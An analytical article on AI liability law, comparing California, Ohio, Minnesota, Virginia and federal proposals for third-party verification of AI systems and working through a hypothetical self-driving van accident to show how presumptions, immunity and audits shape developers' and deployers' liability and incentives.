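A *rebuttable presumption* is something a court assumes to be true until there is enough evidence against it. The protection it gives depends on what evidence is enough to overcome it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. Suppose one of its delivery vans hits a pedestrian and causes $1 million in losses. She sues the company and the software's developer.

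Her lawyers discover an internal test in which the software often missed people in dark clothing. The developer had neither fixed the fault nor told anyone. The lawyers persuade the jury that there is a 70% chance that the developer was careless and that this caused the accident.

With no presumption, the pedestrian wins against the developer, because she only has to show that her claim is more likely than not.

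She would probably also win under the presumption California considered in May 2025. The court would start by assuming that the developer took reasonable care, but the committee's wording let contrary evidence overcome that assumption, and the internal test is contrary evidence. The presumption would have made little difference to most negligence cases, because the injured person has to prove carelessness anyway. Without the internal test, she would probably have lost with or without the presumption.

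The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* contains a much stronger presumption. She would need "clear and convincing evidence" that the developer did one of six listed things, such as acting recklessly or hiding a newly identified risk from the verifier, and that this caused her injury. Courts don't express that standard as a number, but if this jury wanted to be 75% sure, her 70% would not be enough. If the developer had shown the test to the verifier, and the verifier had wrongly accepted it, she could lose even with perfect proof of ordinary carelessness, because that isn't on the list.

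With the immunity in the March 2025 version, she loses unless she can prove that the developer's misconduct was intentional.

The pedestrian's case against the delivery company depends on different evidence. The company's staff had recorded twelve near misses at night, and a manager kept the vans running. The jury thinks there is an 80% chance that keeping them running was reckless and caused the accident.

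She wins against the company if there is no presumption, and also under the May 2025 version, which protected only developers. Ohio's bill protects any defendant, but recklessness is on its list and 80% is above the jury's threshold, so she wins there too. She loses under immunity, because ignoring a danger isn't the same as intending to hurt someone.

| Rule | Is the developer liable? | Is the delivery company liable? |
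|---|---|---|
| No presumption | Yes | Yes |
| Weak presumption for developers (California, May 2025) | Yes | Yes |
| Strong presumption for all defendants (Ohio) | No | Yes, but probably not if it had kept no records |
| Immunity (California, March 2025) | No | No |
| Audit as evidence (California, enacted) | Yes | Yes |

Ohio's result for the delivery company is worrying because the plaintiff wins only because the company recorded near misses. Without those records, she would find it much harder to prove recklessness, and the company would have had no newly identified risk to disclose. A verifier could prevent this by requiring deployers to keep such records. But Ohio's presumption seems to apply even if only the developer dealt with the verifier, in which case the delivery company would have made the verifier no promises.

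Under California's enacted law, an audit could decide a close case. Suppose hearing about a good audit lowers the jury's estimate of the probability that the developer was careless by ten percentage points. That changes the result if the estimate falls from 55% to 45%, but not if it falls from 70% to 60%. An audit of the developer is weaker evidence that the delivery company was careful than that the developer was. It could also hurt the company. If the audit report listed poor performance at night as a limitation, the pedestrian's lawyer would ask why the vans were out at night.

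If a court treats the software as a product, some injured people may be able to sue over a defect without proving carelessness. A presumption of reasonable care would then do little to help the developer. Ohio's presumption is against liability in general, so it could block that claim too.

### Other states and Congress

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) would also create a presumption against liability for any defendant. Unlike Ohio's bill, it doesn't state what evidence would overcome the presumption. The courts would have to decide that, so a deployer could not know in advance how much protection it was getting.

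Both bills improve on California's 2025 versions by protecting a company only against claims about the risks that the verifier examined. If a verifier had checked the delivery vans only for resistance to hacking, neither company could use the presumption against the pedestrian. Both bills also require verifiers to send the state a yearly report listing the systems they have verified, and the state publishes a redacted version. California's enacted law doesn't require such a list, so a deployer there has to rely on the developer or the verifier to confirm that a system was verified.

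Virginia considered bills on verifiers as well but enacted only a study.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The committee mentions no duty or legal protection for deployers in its summary.

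| Measure | Who must hire a verifier? | Effect on a deployer's liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | An audit is relevant evidence | Signed September 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Nobody | Strong presumption against liability | In a House committee as of May 2026 |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Nobody | Presumption against liability, of unclear strength | Introduced March 2026 |
| Virginia's bills | Nobody | None | Enacted only as a study |
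| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | None in the committee's summary | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists two hearings in March 2026, and a witness from Fathom spoke in favour of the bill at the second. In September, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called SB 813 the first such law in the nation (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), so presumably neither Ohio nor Minnesota had passed its bill by then. Xinhua reports that OpenAI was still urging Congress that month to adopt mandatory national requirements.

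In May 2026, the Illinois legislature also voted to make audits compulsory. Its bill, SB 315, requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the governor had signalled that he would sign it. Legislators don't need to offer companies a legal reward for audits that are compulsory, but so far they have proposed such audits mainly for a few very large developers.

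### The case for protecting verified companies

The main argument for legal protection is that companies need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. According to the Ohio Legislative Budget Office's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note*, protection against lawsuits may lead developers and deployers to seek verification. Fathom argues that verifiers lower legal risk, give businesses good incentives, and can adapt their standards as the technology changes. Fathom would benefit from demand for verifiers, but some academics and civil society experts made a similar argument about flexibility.

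Another argument for protection is that it rewards developers for taking care. Suppose a developer's system causes $3 million of harm a year, but the developer pays only $1 million in compensation because most injured people never sue. A strict verification costs $200,000 and would prevent a tenth of the accidents.

| | No verification | Strict verification with legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | $3,000,000 | $2,700,000 |
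| Compensation they receive | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| Harm without compensation | $2,000,000 | $1,950,000 |
| Developer's total cost | $1,000,000 | $950,000 |

The verification is worth its price because it prevents $300,000 of harm. Without legal protection, however, the developer would not buy it, because it would save the developer only $100,000 in compensation. Protection that saves the developer another $150,000 is enough to make it buy the verification, and the injured are then slightly better off as a group. But someone who would have won a lawsuit may now get nothing.

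In January 2026, after the presumption had been removed, the technology trade group TechNet complained that SB 813 "lacks clear incentives". TechNet has a point, but both it and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the March 2025 version, even though that version offered their members almost complete immunity. TechNet preferred established standards bodies and wanted industry to have a larger role. The Chamber objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers.

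In Ohio, Logan Cullis of the American Consumer Institute supported giving companies a stronger defence if they follow recognised practices, but warned against letting the voluntary scheme become effectively mandatory. This comes from Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance*, an AI-written summary of the hearing, so the details may not be exact.

### The case against

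The example above depends on the verifier being strict. Suppose a lenient verifier charges $50,000 and prevents no accidents, but its certificate gives the developer the same protection, worth $150,000. The developer gains $100,000, and injured people lose $150,000 in compensation without any extra safety. The developer gains only $50,000 from the strict certificate, so the lenient one is the better deal for it.

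The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would have an incentive to lower their standards, and that certified developers would have little economic reason to look for new risks. It thought the effect on deployers could be worse. They would be "incentivized not to examine the potential dangers" of a certified system, because what they found could later help prove intentional misconduct.

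Three civil society groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, gave a more extreme example. If a certified armed drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane, the drone's developer would owe the victims nothing, even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate. The groups thought the state should simply regulate AI like other products that can cause substantial harm.

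The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that companies don't need a special defence, because a company that met a certifier's good standards can tell the court so, and an injured person shouldn't lose her claim because the standards were poor. This objection is strong against immunity and Ohio's presumption, but much weaker against a presumption that ordinary evidence can overcome, because the court could still reject a poor standard.

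Ohio's and Minnesota's bills address some of these concerns. They require verifiers to withdraw approval from a company that fails to cooperate with monitoring or to correct a fault. A verifier also loses its licence if a system it verified causes material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, unless the state gives it a chance to fix the problem. This would discourage lenient verifiers, but it might also drive careful ones away from dangerous products, where their work is most useful. Revoking a licence also wouldn't compensate the pedestrian for the $1 million loss.

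### Which design gives deployers a reason to check

Suppose the delivery company could spend $20,000 a year testing the vans at night on its own routes, and this would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million injury from 5% to 1%. The testing would prevent $40,000 of expected harm a year, so under the cost-of-precaution test, the company should do it.

The company's own calculation depends on whether it would have to pay. If it runs the test and acts on the results, it has probably taken reasonable care and so owes nothing for any accidents that still happen. If it skips the test, its expected liability is 5% × $1 million × the injured person's chance of winning. The chances in this table are illustrations.

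| Rule | Injured person's chance of winning | Expected liability if the company skips the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | 80% | $40,000 | Test |
| Audit as evidence | 75% | $37,500 | Test |
| Strong presumption | 20% | $10,000 | Skip |
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | Skip |

The company has a financial reason to test as long as the injured person's chance of winning is above 40%. Below that, it might still test to protect its reputation or because its insurer insists, but a legislature shouldn't count on that.

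California's enacted law is the best of these designs for keeping deployers careful. Under it, an audit of the developer barely changes the deployer's position in court, so the deployer still has nearly all of its reason to check. The May 2025 presumption would also have preserved that reason, since it didn't cover deployers, and might have strengthened it, because injured people who expected to lose against the developer would have focused their claims on the deployer. But that could be hard on a small deployer that can't see the evidence behind the software.

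If legislators want to protect deployers, they could make the protection depend on the deployer's own work. The delivery company could earn a presumption of reasonable care by testing the vans on its routes, recording near misses and following the developer's instructions. Colorado's 2024 law, which the state replaced before it took effect, took roughly this approach. It would have presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it had carried out its duties under the law, including impact assessments and yearly reviews. An injured person could still have challenged how well the deployer carried out those duties.

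The drawback of California's choice is that developers may see little reason to pay for verification. The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of deployers, consumers and government buyers could be enough of an incentive. That will depend largely on what buyers ask for. A large hospital group, for example, could refuse to buy a sepsis predictor unless the developer supplied a verifier's full report, including the list of what the verifier did not assess.
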